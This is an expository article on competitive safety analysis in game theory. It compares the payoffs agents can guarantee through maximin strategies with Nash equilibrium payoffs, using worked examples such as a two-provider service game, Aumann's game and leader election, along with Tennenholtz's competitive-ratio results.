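# Competitive safety analysis: what an agent can guarantee among agents that may exploit it

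## What an agent can guarantee when others may exploit it

Competitive safety analysis is a method in game theory and artificial intelligence for choosing an action when the result also depends on what other agents do. It compares the payoff an agent can guarantee whatever the others do with the payoff it would get if everyone played an equilibrium, the pattern of behaviour that game theorists usually predict. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the method in *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2002), building on an example that Robert Aumann published in 1985. If the guaranteed payoff is close to the equilibrium payoff, the agent's designer can settle for the guarantee without having to guess whether the other agents are clever, careless or hostile.

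Evidence about such guarantees differs in how much it covers. A proof covers every game in a family, but it applies to a real situation only if that situation belongs to the family. A certificate is a bound that a program computes or checks for one strategy, protocol or vehicle. It covers far less than a proof, but it applies to what is actually deployed. Experiments and observation show how people, bidding software and trained AI agents behave in practice. They can reveal weaknesses that no model included, but they can't prove that none remain.

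### Two agents and two providers

A game consists of a set of agents, a list of actions for each, and a rule that gives every agent a numerical payoff for each combination of actions. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) describes a small game that illustrates most of the subject. Two agents each need a service, and each must pick a fast or a slow provider without knowing the other's choice. An agent that has a provider to itself earns 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both pick the same provider, it works at half speed for each, so each earns 3 from the fast one or 2 from the slow one. In the payoff table, the first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

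| | Other agent picks fast | Other agent picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent picks slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

An agent that always picks fast guarantees itself at least 3. It can do better with a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose it picks fast with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p if the other agent picks fast, and 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p if the other agent picks slow. Raising p lowers the first payoff and raises the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.4, where both are 3.6. The other agent can't reduce this by randomising, because any mix of its two actions also gives an expected payoff of 3.6.

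This 3.6 is the agent's safety level, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do. Many authors call it the maximin value or the security level. Picking fast with probability 0.4 is called the safety-level strategy or maximin strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The provider game has three. In two of them, one agent takes the fast provider and earns 6 while the other takes the slow one and earns 4. The agent earning 4 would get only 3 by switching, and the agent earning 6 would get only 2. In the third, each agent picks fast with probability 0.8. Against an agent that does this, fast yields 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 and slow yields 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, so neither agent gains by changing its strategy.

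The mixed equilibrium therefore pays exactly the safety level, even though the two strategies are quite different. The same holds in Tennenholtz's general version, where a lone user gets X from the fast provider and αX from the slow one, for any α between 0.5 and 1. The equilibrium strategy picks the fast provider with probability (2 − α)/(1 + α), the safety-level strategy picks it with probability α/(1 + α), and both have an expected payoff of 1.5αX/(1 + α). The example above has X = 6 and α = 2/3.

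An agent that picks fast with probability 0.8 can count on 3.6 only if the other agent keeps to the equilibrium. If the other agent always picks fast, it gets only 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. An agent that picks fast with probability 0.4 earns 3.6 whatever the other agent does.

### The complaint against equilibrium

In the 2002 paper, Tennenholtz calls equilibrium the most powerful concept available for predicting behaviour, but he objects to using it to advise programmers on which action their agent should take. An equilibrium strategy is good advice only if all the other agents play their part in the same equilibrium, which he considers "an unreasonably strong assumption regarding their rationality". Machines fail, software contains errors, and the people behind the other agents may reason badly or want something unexpected. He makes an exception for games in which every agent has a dominant strategy,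 one that is best whatever the others do, but notes that such games are rare.

The provider game suggests that an agent playing its equilibrium strategy can earn less than the equilibrium payoff even when the other agent is rational and means no harm. When one agent picks fast with probability 0.8, the other earns 3.6 from either provider, so it has no reason to mix in the proportion that the equilibrium requires. It can pick fast every time without lowering its own payoff, but the first agent's payoff then drops to 3.2. The gap can be much wider. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) constructs a game with three actions per player whose only equilibrium has a payoff of 5.75. The safety level is 5.5, but the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2.5, and the reply that lowers the payoff to 2.5 is a best response to that strategy.

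Having several equilibria makes matters worse, because agents may aim for different ones. If each agent in the provider game aims for the equilibrium that gives it 6, both pick fast and get 3. If each aims for the equilibrium that gives the other agent 6, both get 2. If both toss a coin to choose between the two equilibria, each averages 3.75, which happens to be slightly above the safety level. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a larger game in which each player can guarantee 2, but the same coin-tossing over its two equilibria averages only 1.75.

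Every equilibrium pays each agent at least its safety level. An agent's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so it earns at least as much against them as the safety-level strategy would, and the safety-level strategy earns at least the safety level against anyone. This result is the standard defence of equilibrium, but it assumes the point at issue, which is whether the other agents will play the equilibrium too. The result is more useful as the starting point for Tennenholtz's comparison. Since the safety level can never exceed an equilibrium payoff, the comparison measures how far below it lies. He calls a strategy C-competitive if it guarantees at least 1/C of what the agent would get in equilibrium.

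If a trusted third party tossed a coin and sent one agent to each provider, both would expect 5, well above 3.6. Tennenholtz shows that the third party can also separate the agents without giving orders, by promising one agent an extra 10 if both pick fast and the other an extra 10 if both pick slow. The first agent then does better with fast whatever the other picks, and the second does better with slow, so they choose different providers and the third party never has to pay. This works only if the agents trust the promises. Without such a third party, an agent can still count on its safety level.

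Playing safe can also lower an agent's payoff. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2023) shares the worry that equilibrium play can leave an agent with very little, but objects that the maximin strategy treats all opponents as trying to minimise the agent's payoff, even against their own interest, which leads to "exceedingly conservative play". In the provider game, an agent that sticks to 0.4 earns 3.6 against a neighbour who always takes the slow provider, when it could have earned 6. If it had good reason to expect such a neighbour, playing 0.4 would be hard to defend. So the case for the safety level depends partly on how little the agent knows about the others, and partly on how little payoff it gives up.

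### Why the conflict disappears in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. The provider game is general-sum, meaning that both agents can gain or both can lose. They both do better by using different providers.

Imagine now that the other agent stops caring about service and wants only to hold the first agent's payoff down. That turns the provider game into a zero-sum game. If neither side can randomise, it matters a great deal who has to commit first. An agent that must reveal its pick does best with fast, the opponent also picks fast, and the agent gets 3. If the opponent must reveal its pick instead, it chooses fast, the agent answers with slow, and the agent gets 4. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies always close this gap in two-player games with finitely many actions. Write u(s, t) for the agent's expected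 payoff when it plays s and the opponent plays t. Then

max over s of (min over t of u(s, t)) = min over t of (max over s of u(s, t)).

This is the minimax theorem, and game theorists call the common number the value of the game, which here is 3.6. The agent can guarantee itself at least 3.6 by committing to pick fast with probability 0.4, and the opponent can limit the agent to at most 3.6 by committing to pick fast with probability 0.8.

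In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play and safe play are the same. The opponent's best response is also the response that hurts the agent most, so the agent's equilibrium payoff is the least its strategy can earn. Since an equilibrium pays at least the safety level, the equilibrium strategy guarantees that level. Designers of poker programs could therefore aim for an equilibrium and get robustness along with it. The argument fails without the zero-sum condition, because what is best for the opponents may then have little to do with what is worst for the agent.

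The theorem still helps in general-sum games. An agent can ignore the other side's payoffs, assume that the other side is trying to minimise the agent's payoff, and solve the resulting zero-sum game, whose value is the agent's safety level. The agent needs to know only its own payoffs, whereas finding an equilibrium requires everyone's. With two players, the computation is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In the provider game, the agent maximises v subject to 3p + 4(1 − p) ≥ v and 6p + 2(1 − p) ≥ v, with p between 0 and 1. There is one inequality for each action of the other agent. With more agents, there is one for each combination of the others' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Finding an equilibrium is hard even with two players. As Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out, nobody knows an algorithm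 that finds a mixed equilibrium in polynomial time.

Even knowing only its own payoffs demands a lot of an agent. It must have a complete list of the actions the others can take and know how each would affect its payoff. The guarantee doesn't cover an action missing from the list.

### Measuring how far a strategy falls short

In two-player zero-sum games, researchers measure a strategy's weakness by its exploitability, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) defines as the amount a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. In the hostile version of the provider game, the safety-level strategy has an exploitability of zero. Picking fast with probability 0.8 guarantees 3.2, while the best possible guarantee is 3.6, so its exploitability is 0.4. Always picking fast has an exploitability of 0.6, and always picking slow has one of 1.6.

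Papers define exploitability differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) defines it for a pair of strategies, as the average of what the two players could gain by deviating. If both sides of the hostile provider game pick fast with probability 0.8, the agent can gain nothing by deviating and the opponent can gain 0.4, so the exploitability under this definition is 0.2.

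The measure is not meaningful in games that are not zero-sum. In the original provider game, an agent that knows its neighbour picks fast with probability 0.4 will always pick fast and earn 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8. It has taken advantage of the neighbour's caution, but the neighbour still gets its 3.6.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers in different fields mean different things by "safe", so readers can easily mistake a result about one meaning for a result about another.

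For Tennenholtz, safety is a guaranteed payoff, and one strategy is safer than another if its lowest expected payoff is higher.

Designers of game-playing programs often call a program safe if its loss relative to a baseline is bounded. Li and Huang's agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and departs from it to profit from a weak opponent. It adopts a new strategy only if its expected payoff against the worst possible opponent would fall below the value of the game by no more than a budget fixed in advance. With a budget of zero, the agent guarantees an expected payoff of at least the value of the game. No one can compute an exact equilibrium of a very large game, so some researchers measure loss relative to the program's starting strategy. A program that is safe in this sense can still lose heavily if its starting strategy was bad.

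In software verification, safety means that a system never reaches a forbidden state. Manolios and Trefler, in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who distinguished safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Alpern, Demers and Schneider (1985), in *Safety without Stuttering*, gave one of the formal definitions. A single bad run violates a safety property, however well the system behaves on average.

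Engineers apply the same idea to vehicles and robots, again using von Neumann's max and min. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) uses an approach in which the designer marks a set of failure states and computes every state from which even the best possible control cannot avoid them under worst-case disturbances. The computation is a zero-sum game in which the controller maximizes the system's smallest distance from failure along its path and the disturbance minimizes it.

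In the original provider game, the three meanings favour different strategies.

| Probability of picking fast | Lowest expected payoff | Shortfall below 3.6 | Lowest payoff in a single play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 |

An agent that wants the highest guaranteed expected payoff, 3.6, picks fast with probability 0.4. If it can accept a guarantee up to 0.5 lower, it can also use the equilibrium strategy, but it can't pick fast every time. If it instead goes bankrupt as soon as a single play pays less than 3, it has to pick fast every time, because any strategy that sometimes picks slow, including the safety-level strategy, will sometimes pay 2 if the other agent also picks slow.

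## Proofs for two players: when a guarantee costs nothing

Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985) contains another game whose mixed equilibrium payoff equals the safety level, as in the provider game. This example inspired Tennenholtz to look for such cases. The two players have two actions each, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 picks left | Player 2 picks right |
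|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Player 1 picks bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

No cell of this table is stable. From top-left, player 1 would switch to bottom to get 6. Player 2 would then switch to right, player 1 back to top, and player 2 back to left, which returns them to top-left. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each player picks each action half the time and expects 3.

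Player 1 can guarantee itself 3, the same payoff it would get in equilibrium, by picking top three-quarters of the time. If it picks top with probability p, it expects 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p against left and 4p against right, and both equal 3 at p = 3/4. The equilibrium mix, which picks top half the time, guarantees only 2, because if player 2 always picks right, player 1 gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half. Player 2 loses nothing by always picking right, since left and right both give it 3 against the even mix.

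The even mix can also do better, though, earning player 1 an expected 4 if player 2 always picks left. Playing it is a bet on player 2's behaviour, and the equilibrium doesn't improve the odds of that bet.

### The dispute over unprofitable games

Game theorists call a game unprofitable if its equilibrium gives the players no more than they could guarantee themselves. John Harsanyi singled out these games in 1966 and, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven report, held that rational players should use their safety-level strategies in them. One of his examples is more lopsided than Aumann's. Player 1 can guarantee 1.5, the same amount it expects in equilibrium, but its equilibrium strategy yields only 0.4 if player 2 always picks whichever of its two actions is worse for player 1.

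Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, were less certain. According to Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, they did not know what to recommend in such a game, but thought the safety-level strategies seemed preferable. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, writing of such games, in a line that Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote, that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". The 1972 article is not a general endorsement of caution, since it is mainly about zero-sum games that unfold move by move, where it casts doubt on the usual case for minimax play.

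The standard objection is that two safety-level strategies are usually not best replies to each other. In Aumann's game, player 2's safety-level strategy is to pick left a quarter of the time. If player 1 expects this, it should pick top every time and earn 3.5. If player 2 expects player 1 to pick top three-quarters of the time, it should pick left every time and earn 4.5. Each player therefore has a reason not to play safe once it believes the other will.

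This is a good objection to safe play as a prediction, but a weaker one to safe play as advice to a single agent. If player 2 abandons caution and always picks left, player 1 still gets 3 by keeping to its safety-level strategy. If player 1 instead tries to exploit player 2's caution, it can gain 0.5, but it loses 1 if player 2 does the same, because top-left gives player 1 only 2.

The case for the equilibrium mix is also weaker than the objection suggests, because here, as in the provider game, each player in equilibrium would do just as well with any other strategy. The usual defence of equilibrium is that each player does its part because it expects the other to. In an article on correlated equilibrium, Aumann later wrote that many people would find this "a plain old circular argument: consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He thought equilibrium made sense if, for some specified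 reason, the players already knew each other's strategies.

Players can do better than either strategy allows. *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* (Eilon, 1973) points out that they can often beat the maximin payoff, but only with restraint and co-operation. In Aumann's game they could agree to draw top-left with probability 0.6 and bottom-left with probability 0.4, for an expected 3.6 each. But if the draw gave top-left, player 1 could get 6 instead of 2 by switching to bottom, and if it gave bottom-left, player 2 could get 4 instead of 0 by switching to right. Without some way to bind each other, they are back to an expected 3 each. In laboratory tests, people have sometimes favoured the safe strategy and sometimes the equilibrium one.

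### Why the two values agree

Tennenholtz proved that the coincidence holds for a family of games with two players and two actions each. He assumes that a player's two actions never give it equal payoffs against the same action by the other player, and that neither player has a dominated action, one that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. His Theorem 1 states that if a player's safety-level strategy is mixed, its safety level equals its expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

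The proof needs only a little algebra. Write player 1's payoffs as follows, leaving out player 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | b |
| **Bottom** | c | d |

Take the equilibrium first. Since neither row dominates the other, top is better against one column and bottom is better against the other. So a − c and d − b are either both positive or both negative. Player 2 can make player 1 indifferent between its rows by picking left with a probability q that satisfies

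qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d, which gives q = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

The denominator is the sum of a − c and d − b, which have the same sign, so q lies strictly between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, player 1 has a mix that makes player 2 indifferent. The two mixes form an equilibrium, because an indifferent player can't gain by deviating. Player 1's payoff in it is

qa + (1 − q)b = (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d).

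Now take the guarantee. If player 1 picks top with probability p, its payoff against each column is a straight line in p, and neither line is flat, because a differs from c and b differs from d. Suppose the best guarantee comes at some p strictly between 0 and 1. The lines must cross there, since otherwise player 1 could raise the lower one by moving p slightly. Hence

pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d, which gives p = (d − c)/(a − b − c + d).

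Substituting this p into the left-hand side gives (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d) again, which completes the proof. In Aumann's game the formula gives (0 − 24)/(2 − 4 − 6 + 0) = 3.

The formula doesn't include player 2's payoffs. This is obvious for the safety level but may be surprising for the equilibrium payoff. Player 2's equilibrium mix has to keep player 1 indifferent, so player 1's payoffs determine both that mix and what player 1 earns against it. Player 2's payoffs affect only player 1's equilibrium mix. If player 2's 6 in Aumann's game rises to 10, player 1's equilibrium probability of picking top falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the payoff this mix guarantees falls from 2 to 4/3. Player 1's equilibrium payoff and safety level both stay at 3.

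Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove a more general result for two-player games with any finite number of actions. An equilibrium gives a player exactly its safety level if and only if the other player's equilibrium strategy also minimizes the first player's best attainable payoff. In Aumann's game, player 2 picks left half the time out of self-interest, and an enemy trying to ruin player 1 would do the same. Player 1 therefore loses nothing by preparing for an enemy, because it faces the same behaviour in equilibrium.

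### When the best guarantee comes from a single action

The theorem requires a mixed safety-level strategy, and Tennenholtz gives a game in which this matters.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Right is the worse column for player 1 in both rows, so an enemy would always pick it. Player 1's best reply is to always pick bottom, which guarantees 50. In the game's only equilibrium, player 2 acts in its own interest and picks left a fifth of the time, and player 1's expected payoff is 52. In every game that meets the theorem's other conditions, the safety-level strategy is pure if the same column is worse for player 1 in both rows, and mixed if the worse column differs between the rows.

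The guarantee is only 2 less than player 1's equilibrium payoff of 52, and in exchange player 1 avoids the risk of getting only 45, which is what its equilibrium mix earns if player 2 always picks right. The gap can be much larger. If we change only the 60 in the table, to 99, the guarantee is still 50, but player 1's equilibrium payoff rises to 1040/11, or about 94.5. Player 2 now picks left ten times in eleven, and an agent that always prepares for right gives up almost half of the payoff it could expect.

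A third action can do even more damage. Ismail starts from an unprofitable game equivalent to one of Aumann and Maschler's, in which the players can guarantee themselves 3 and 4, the same as their equilibrium payoffs. He then gives both players an extra action called "trick". A player who picks it gets 0, and an opponent who picks one of the old actions gets −ε, a tiny loss. The old equilibrium survives, because nobody would give up a payoff of 3 or 4 for 0. But the most either player can now guarantee is 0, by picking trick.

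This example shows how much a guarantee can depend on actions that no sensible opponent would take. Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, makes the same complaint with a game in which the equilibrium strategy guarantees 0 and the safety-level strategy guarantees 1. Player 2 could hold player 1 to 0 only by lowering his own payoff. The complaint is fair if the agent knows the other player's payoffs and trusts that player to pursue them, but much of the appeal of a guarantee is that it needs neither assumption.

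Player 1 can also remedy the problem in the trick game by accepting a slightly lower guarantee. If ε is 0.01, returning to its old safety-level strategy lowers its guarantee from 0 to −0.01 but earns it 3 unless player 2 picks trick. A designer who insists on the highest possible guarantee therefore gives up 3 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01.

### Voting for a leader

Tennenholtz extends the result to some games with more than two actions, starting from a problem in distributed computing called leader election. Two agents each vote for one of two candidates. If they agree, the winner leads and both agents benefit, though perhaps not equally. If they disagree, both get 0.

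Suppose an agent gets x if both agents vote for candidate 1, y if both vote for candidate 2, and nothing if they disagree. If it votes for candidate 1 with probability y/(x + y), its expected payoff is xy/(x + y) however the other agent votes. This is also its payoff in the mixed equilibrium. An agent that votes this way votes more often for the candidate it likes less. With x = 3 and y = 1, it votes for its favourite only a quarter of the time, because agreeing on its favourite is worth three times as much.

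Leader election is what Tennenholtz calls a set-theoretic game. Each player's payoff depends only on which two actions are chosen, so it stays the same if the players swap actions. The provider game is not set-theoretic, because an agent's payoff depends on which of the two agents gets the fast provider.

Tennenholtz proves that in two-player set-theoretic games with finitely many actions, any equilibrium in which both players use every action with positive probability pays each player exactly its safety level. Let m be player 2's mixed strategy in such an equilibrium, and let v be player 1's payoff. Player 1 is indifferent among its actions against m, so each action earns v. If player 1 plays m itself, it earns v against every action of player 2, because swapping the players' actions doesn't change player 1's payoff. Player 1 can't guarantee more than v, since no equilibrium pays a player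 less than its safety level.

Player 1 gets its guarantee by playing the other player's equilibrium strategy. If three candidates are worth 1, 2 and 3 to player 1, it votes for them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and its expected payoff is 6/11 whatever the other player does.

Two-player games outside this family can have the same property. Hargreaves Heap and Seven credit Manfred Holler (1990) with characterising unprofitable games with two actions per player, and Vitaly Pruzhansky (2011) with studying two-player games that have a completely mixed equilibrium, one that uses every action. The values match in such a game if the player has a mix of actions that earns the same payoff against every action of the other player. That payoff must equal v, because the mix also earns it against the other player's equilibrium strategy.

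### Which equilibrium the guarantee matches

All these results compare the guarantee with a mixed equilibrium, whose payoff can be much lower than that of other equilibria in the same game. In leader election, suppose every agreement is worth 1. A safe voter tosses a coin and expects 1/2, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for both voters to choose candidate 1, or for both to choose candidate 2, and each of these has a payoff of 1. With ten candidates, agreement is still worth 1, while the guarantee and the payoff of the equilibrium that mixes over all ten fall to 1/10.

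The two-action games covered by Theorem 1 have either no pure equilibrium, like Aumann's game, or two, like leader election and the provider game. Where there are two, both give the player strictly more than its guarantee. Suppose top-left is one of them. Then a must be greater than c, or player 1 would switch to bottom. The guarantee, pa + (1 − p)c with p strictly between 0 and 1, is therefore less than a. The same argument works for any other cell.

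The equilibrium that the guarantee matches is always the player's worst. Tennenholtz's formal definition of a C-competitive strategy also uses the lowest equilibrium payoff as its benchmark. Tossing a coin in leader election is therefore 1-competitive, the best possible score, though it would be only 2-competitive if the benchmark were the best equilibrium.

Two strangers with no convention and no way to communicate can't count on agreeing, so they may not be able to get a payoff of 1. But if an agent has good reason to think that the other votes for candidate 1 four times in five, voting for candidate 1 earns it 0.8 on average, while the safe strategy earns 0.5 against every opponent. The guarantee matches the best equilibrium payoff only in games like Aumann's, where the mixed equilibrium is the only equilibrium.

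### What two cautious players earn

In the games covered by Theorem 1, a player's safety-level strategy earns the same payoff against both of the other player's actions, so the player receives exactly what it is guaranteed. With more actions, a cautious player may often receive more than its guarantee. Hargreaves Heap and Seven therefore argue that comparisons should use the payoffs players receive. Their main example is the earlier game with three actions per player.

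| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In equilibrium, both players pick x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. The safety-level strategy never picks x. It picks y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, which earns 5.5 against x or z and 6.5 against y. If both players use this strategy, each earns 6.125 because the other often picks y, compared with 5.75 each in equilibrium.

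The guarantee is lower than the equilibrium payoff here because no mix earns the same against all three actions. The equations for such a mix have a solution with a payoff of exactly 5.75, but it gives x a probability of −1/8.

| Player 1's strategy | Against an equilibrium player | Against a safe player | Against the worst reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5.75 | 5.625 | 2.5 |
| Safety-level | 5.75 | 6.125 | 5.5 |

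In a population of only these two types, cautious players do at least as well as equilibrium players against every opponent. Against other opponents, equilibrium players can do better. If player 2 always picks x, for example, the equilibrium strategy earns 6.5 and the safety-level strategy earns 5.5.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when each player has only two actions, two safe players can never both earn more than they would in every equilibrium. If they did, each would earn more than its own safety level, since no equilibrium gives a player less than that. Each player's safety-level strategy must then earn more against one of its opponent's actions than against the other. Left will denote the column where player 1's strategy earns more, and top the row where player 2's does.

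Only player 2's choice of right limits player 1's guarantee. Player 1 must pick top at least sometimes, because otherwise player 2 would earn no more than its safety level. If top did worse than bottom against right, player 1 could raise its guarantee by picking top less often. So top must do at least as well as bottom against right. By the same argument, left must do at least as well as right for player 2 when player 1 picks bottom.

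If top-left is an equilibrium, it gives both players at least what they get when both play safe. If player 1 would rather switch from top-left to bottom, then bottom-left is an equilibrium and gives player 1 at least that much. If player 2 would rather switch from top-left to right, then top-right is an equilibrium and gives player 2 at least that much. In every case, some equilibrium gives one of the players at least what that player gets when both play safe, which contradicts the assumption.

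This argument can fail if one player has just one extra action. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a game with two rows and three columns in which two safe players earn 7/3 each, while the only equilibrium pays 3/2 and 2. They also show that safe players in such games still do better after a slight change in the payoffs; the same is true of equilibrium players in games where they do better.

To see how often safe play matches, beats or falls short of equilibrium play, Hargreaves Heap and Seven counted all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions per player in which the payoffs are the ranks 1 to 9 and nobody randomises. A third of these games have exactly one pure equilibrium. In 72.72% of that third, safe play and equilibrium play coincide. Two safe players both do better than in the equilibrium in 3.86%, and both do worse in 23.42%. Hargreaves Heap and Seven correctly conclude that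 neither rule is always better, but these figures favour equilibrium play where players manage to reach the equilibrium. The count gives every ranking of payoffs the same weight, so it doesn't measure how often real agents meet each kind of game.

Even knowing the players' incentives isn't enough to tell whether two safe players get more or less than they would in equilibrium. If each player receives a bonus that depends only on what the other player does, best replies and equilibria stay the same, because no player can affect its own bonus. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct two games that differ only by such bonuses. In both games, the equilibrium payoff is 5.25 and the safety-level strategy is a single action that guarantees 4. When both players play safe, each gets 6 in one game and 5 in the other.

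The comparison between two safe players and two equilibrium players also assumes that the agent's opponent follows the same rule. That makes sense for the evolutionary argument that Hargreaves Heap and Seven want to answer, in which successful rules spread through a population. But a designer who chooses a strategy for one agent can't choose the opponent's.

In the 3 × 3 game, the assumption matters little. An opponent who knows that the agent plays safe does best by always picking y, which raises the opponent's payoff to 7.625 and the agent's to 6.5.

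It matters more in another of their examples, a model of conflict in which each player divides resources of R between arms and production, and the players share the total output in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends half its resources on arms and ends up with 0.5R. A safe player spends about 0.414R on arms, which guarantees it 0.172R. Two safe players receive 0.586R each because they waste less on arms. But an opponent who expects safe play does best by spending about 0.496R on arms, which raises the opponent's payoff to 0.594R and lowers the safe player's to 0.496R, slightly below its equilibrium payoff.

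## Proofs for many agents: shared services and auctions

When an agent faces many others, its safety level rarely equals an equilibrium payoff exactly, so theorists try to bound the shortfall. Tennenholtz wanted a bound that survives as the crowd grows. He takes a sequence of games in which one agent always has the same actions but faces one other agent, then two, then three and so on, and he asks a single strategy t to serve in all of them. Write nash(n) for the agent's lowest payoff in any equilibrium of the game with n agents, and val(t, n) for the least that t can earn on average in that game, whatever the others do. Then t is a C-competitive safety strategy if

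lim as n → ∞ of nash(n) / val(t, n) ≤ C.

A 2-competitive strategy thus guarantees at least about half the equilibrium payoff when there are many agents. The guarantee does not cover small groups. The payoff itself can also shrink towards zero as n grows, since only the ratio has to stay bounded.

In later work on advertising auctions, Tennenholtz compared the guarantee with the agent's best equilibrium instead of its worst. This is a harder test, so a ratio of 2 does not mean the same thing in the two settings.

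### Sharing a fast and a slow provider

The provider game extends to n agents. Each provider splits its speed equally among its users, so if k agents use the same provider, each gets X/k from the fast one or αX/k from the slow one.

As long as each provider has at least one user, the fast provider gives its users X in total and the slow one gives αX, however the agents divide. The average payoff is therefore (1 + α)X/n. In a pure equilibrium, roughly n/(1 + α) agents use the fast provider, which makes the payoffs at the two providers nearly equal. At least one agent earns no more than the average, and because the agents are interchangeable, our agent is that one in some equilibrium. The equilibrium payoff nash(n) is therefore at most (1 + α)X/n.

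For the guarantee, Tennenholtz keeps the mix from the two-agent game and picks the fast provider with probability α/(1 + α). Suppose a of the other agents use the fast provider and b use the slow one, with a + b = n − 1. The agent expects

αX/(1 + α) × [1/(a + 1) + 1/(b + 1)].

The two denominators always add up to n + 1, and the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are equal. The worst the others can do is to split evenly, which leaves the agent with

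4αX / ((1 + α)(n + 1)).

Dividing the equilibrium bound by this guarantee gives (1 + α)²/(4α), times a factor (n + 1)/n that tends to 1 as n grows. The ratio is 9/8 at α = 1/2 and falls to 1 at α = 1. An agent that knows only that the slow provider is at least half as fast as the other can therefore secure at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff when there are many agents.

With 101 agents, X = 600 and α = 2/3, in one equilibrium 61 agents use the fast provider and earn 9.84 each, while 40 use the slow one and earn 10 each. The mix guarantees an agent 9.41. The choice of benchmark hardly matters here, because agents earn almost the same from either provider in every pure equilibrium.

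If the slow provider is much slower, the formula gives a worse ratio, since the mix sends the agent there most of the time. Tennenholtz therefore has the agent always pick the fast provider when α is below 1/3. At worst, every other agent picks it too and the agent gets X/n, so the ratio is at most 1 + α. Both rules give 4/3 at α = 1/3, so the ratio is at most 4/3 for any two speeds.

With m providers of speeds α₁ to αₘ, the agent picks each provider with a probability proportional to 1/αᵢ. The ratio of the equilibrium payoff to the guaranteed payoff is then the average speed multiplied by the average of the 1/αᵢ. A network is k-regular if its average speed is at most k times its lowest speed, and in such a network the ratio can't exceed k. This bound is crude. For speeds 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the smallest k is 1.53, which guarantees 65% of the equilibrium payoff, while the actual ratio is 1.09,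 which guarantees 92%.

### Why the agent can do better than 8/9

These theorems are correct, but the strategy behind them is not the best one when there are many agents. An agent can guarantee nearly all of the equilibrium payoff by picking each provider with probability proportional to the provider's speed rather than to the inverse of that speed.

Let A be the sum of the speeds αᵢ, and let Lᵢ be the number of users at provider i if the agent picks it, including the agent. The agent picks provider i with probability αᵢ/A and gets αᵢX/Lᵢ there, so its expected payoff is X/A times the sum of αᵢ²/Lᵢ. The numbers Lᵢ add up to n + m − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of αᵢ²/Lᵢ is at least A²/(n + m − 1), so the agent gets at least AX/(n + m − 1) whatever the others do. In its worst equilibrium, it gets at most AX/n. The ratio of this equilibrium payoff to the guaranteed payoff is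 therefore at most (n + m − 1)/n, which tends to 1 as n grows, for any fixed number of providers and any speeds.

In the example with 101 agents, this means picking the fast provider with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, which raises the guarantee from 9.41 to 9.80. The difference can be much larger. With speeds 1, 1 and 0.01, an agent using the inverse rule picks the slowest provider 98% of the time and is guaranteed less than a twentieth of the equilibrium payoff. The original mix is still right for two agents, but the new one is already better with three agents in the provider game with X = 6 and α = 2/3, where picking the fast provider with probability 0.6 guarantees 2.6 and picking it with probability 0.4 guarantees 2.4.

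This is because the payoff X/k rises steeply as a provider empties, so an agent that sometimes goes there gains more than it loses at the crowded provider. The other agents therefore do the most harm by spreading out as they would in equilibrium.

Tennenholtz's complaint that equilibrium strategies are dangerous is weak in this game when there are many agents, because the symmetric mixed equilibrium also picks the fast provider with probability close to 1/(1 + α). But another part of his argument becomes stronger, because an agent that distrusts everybody gives up even less than he claimed.

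The guarantee also differs from what a cautious agent should expect to earn, a distinction that Hargreaves Heap and Seven emphasize in two-player games. If all 101 agents used the 0.4 mix, about 40 would be on the fast provider and 60 on the slow one. The providers would still hand out 1,000 in total, so each agent would average about 9.90.

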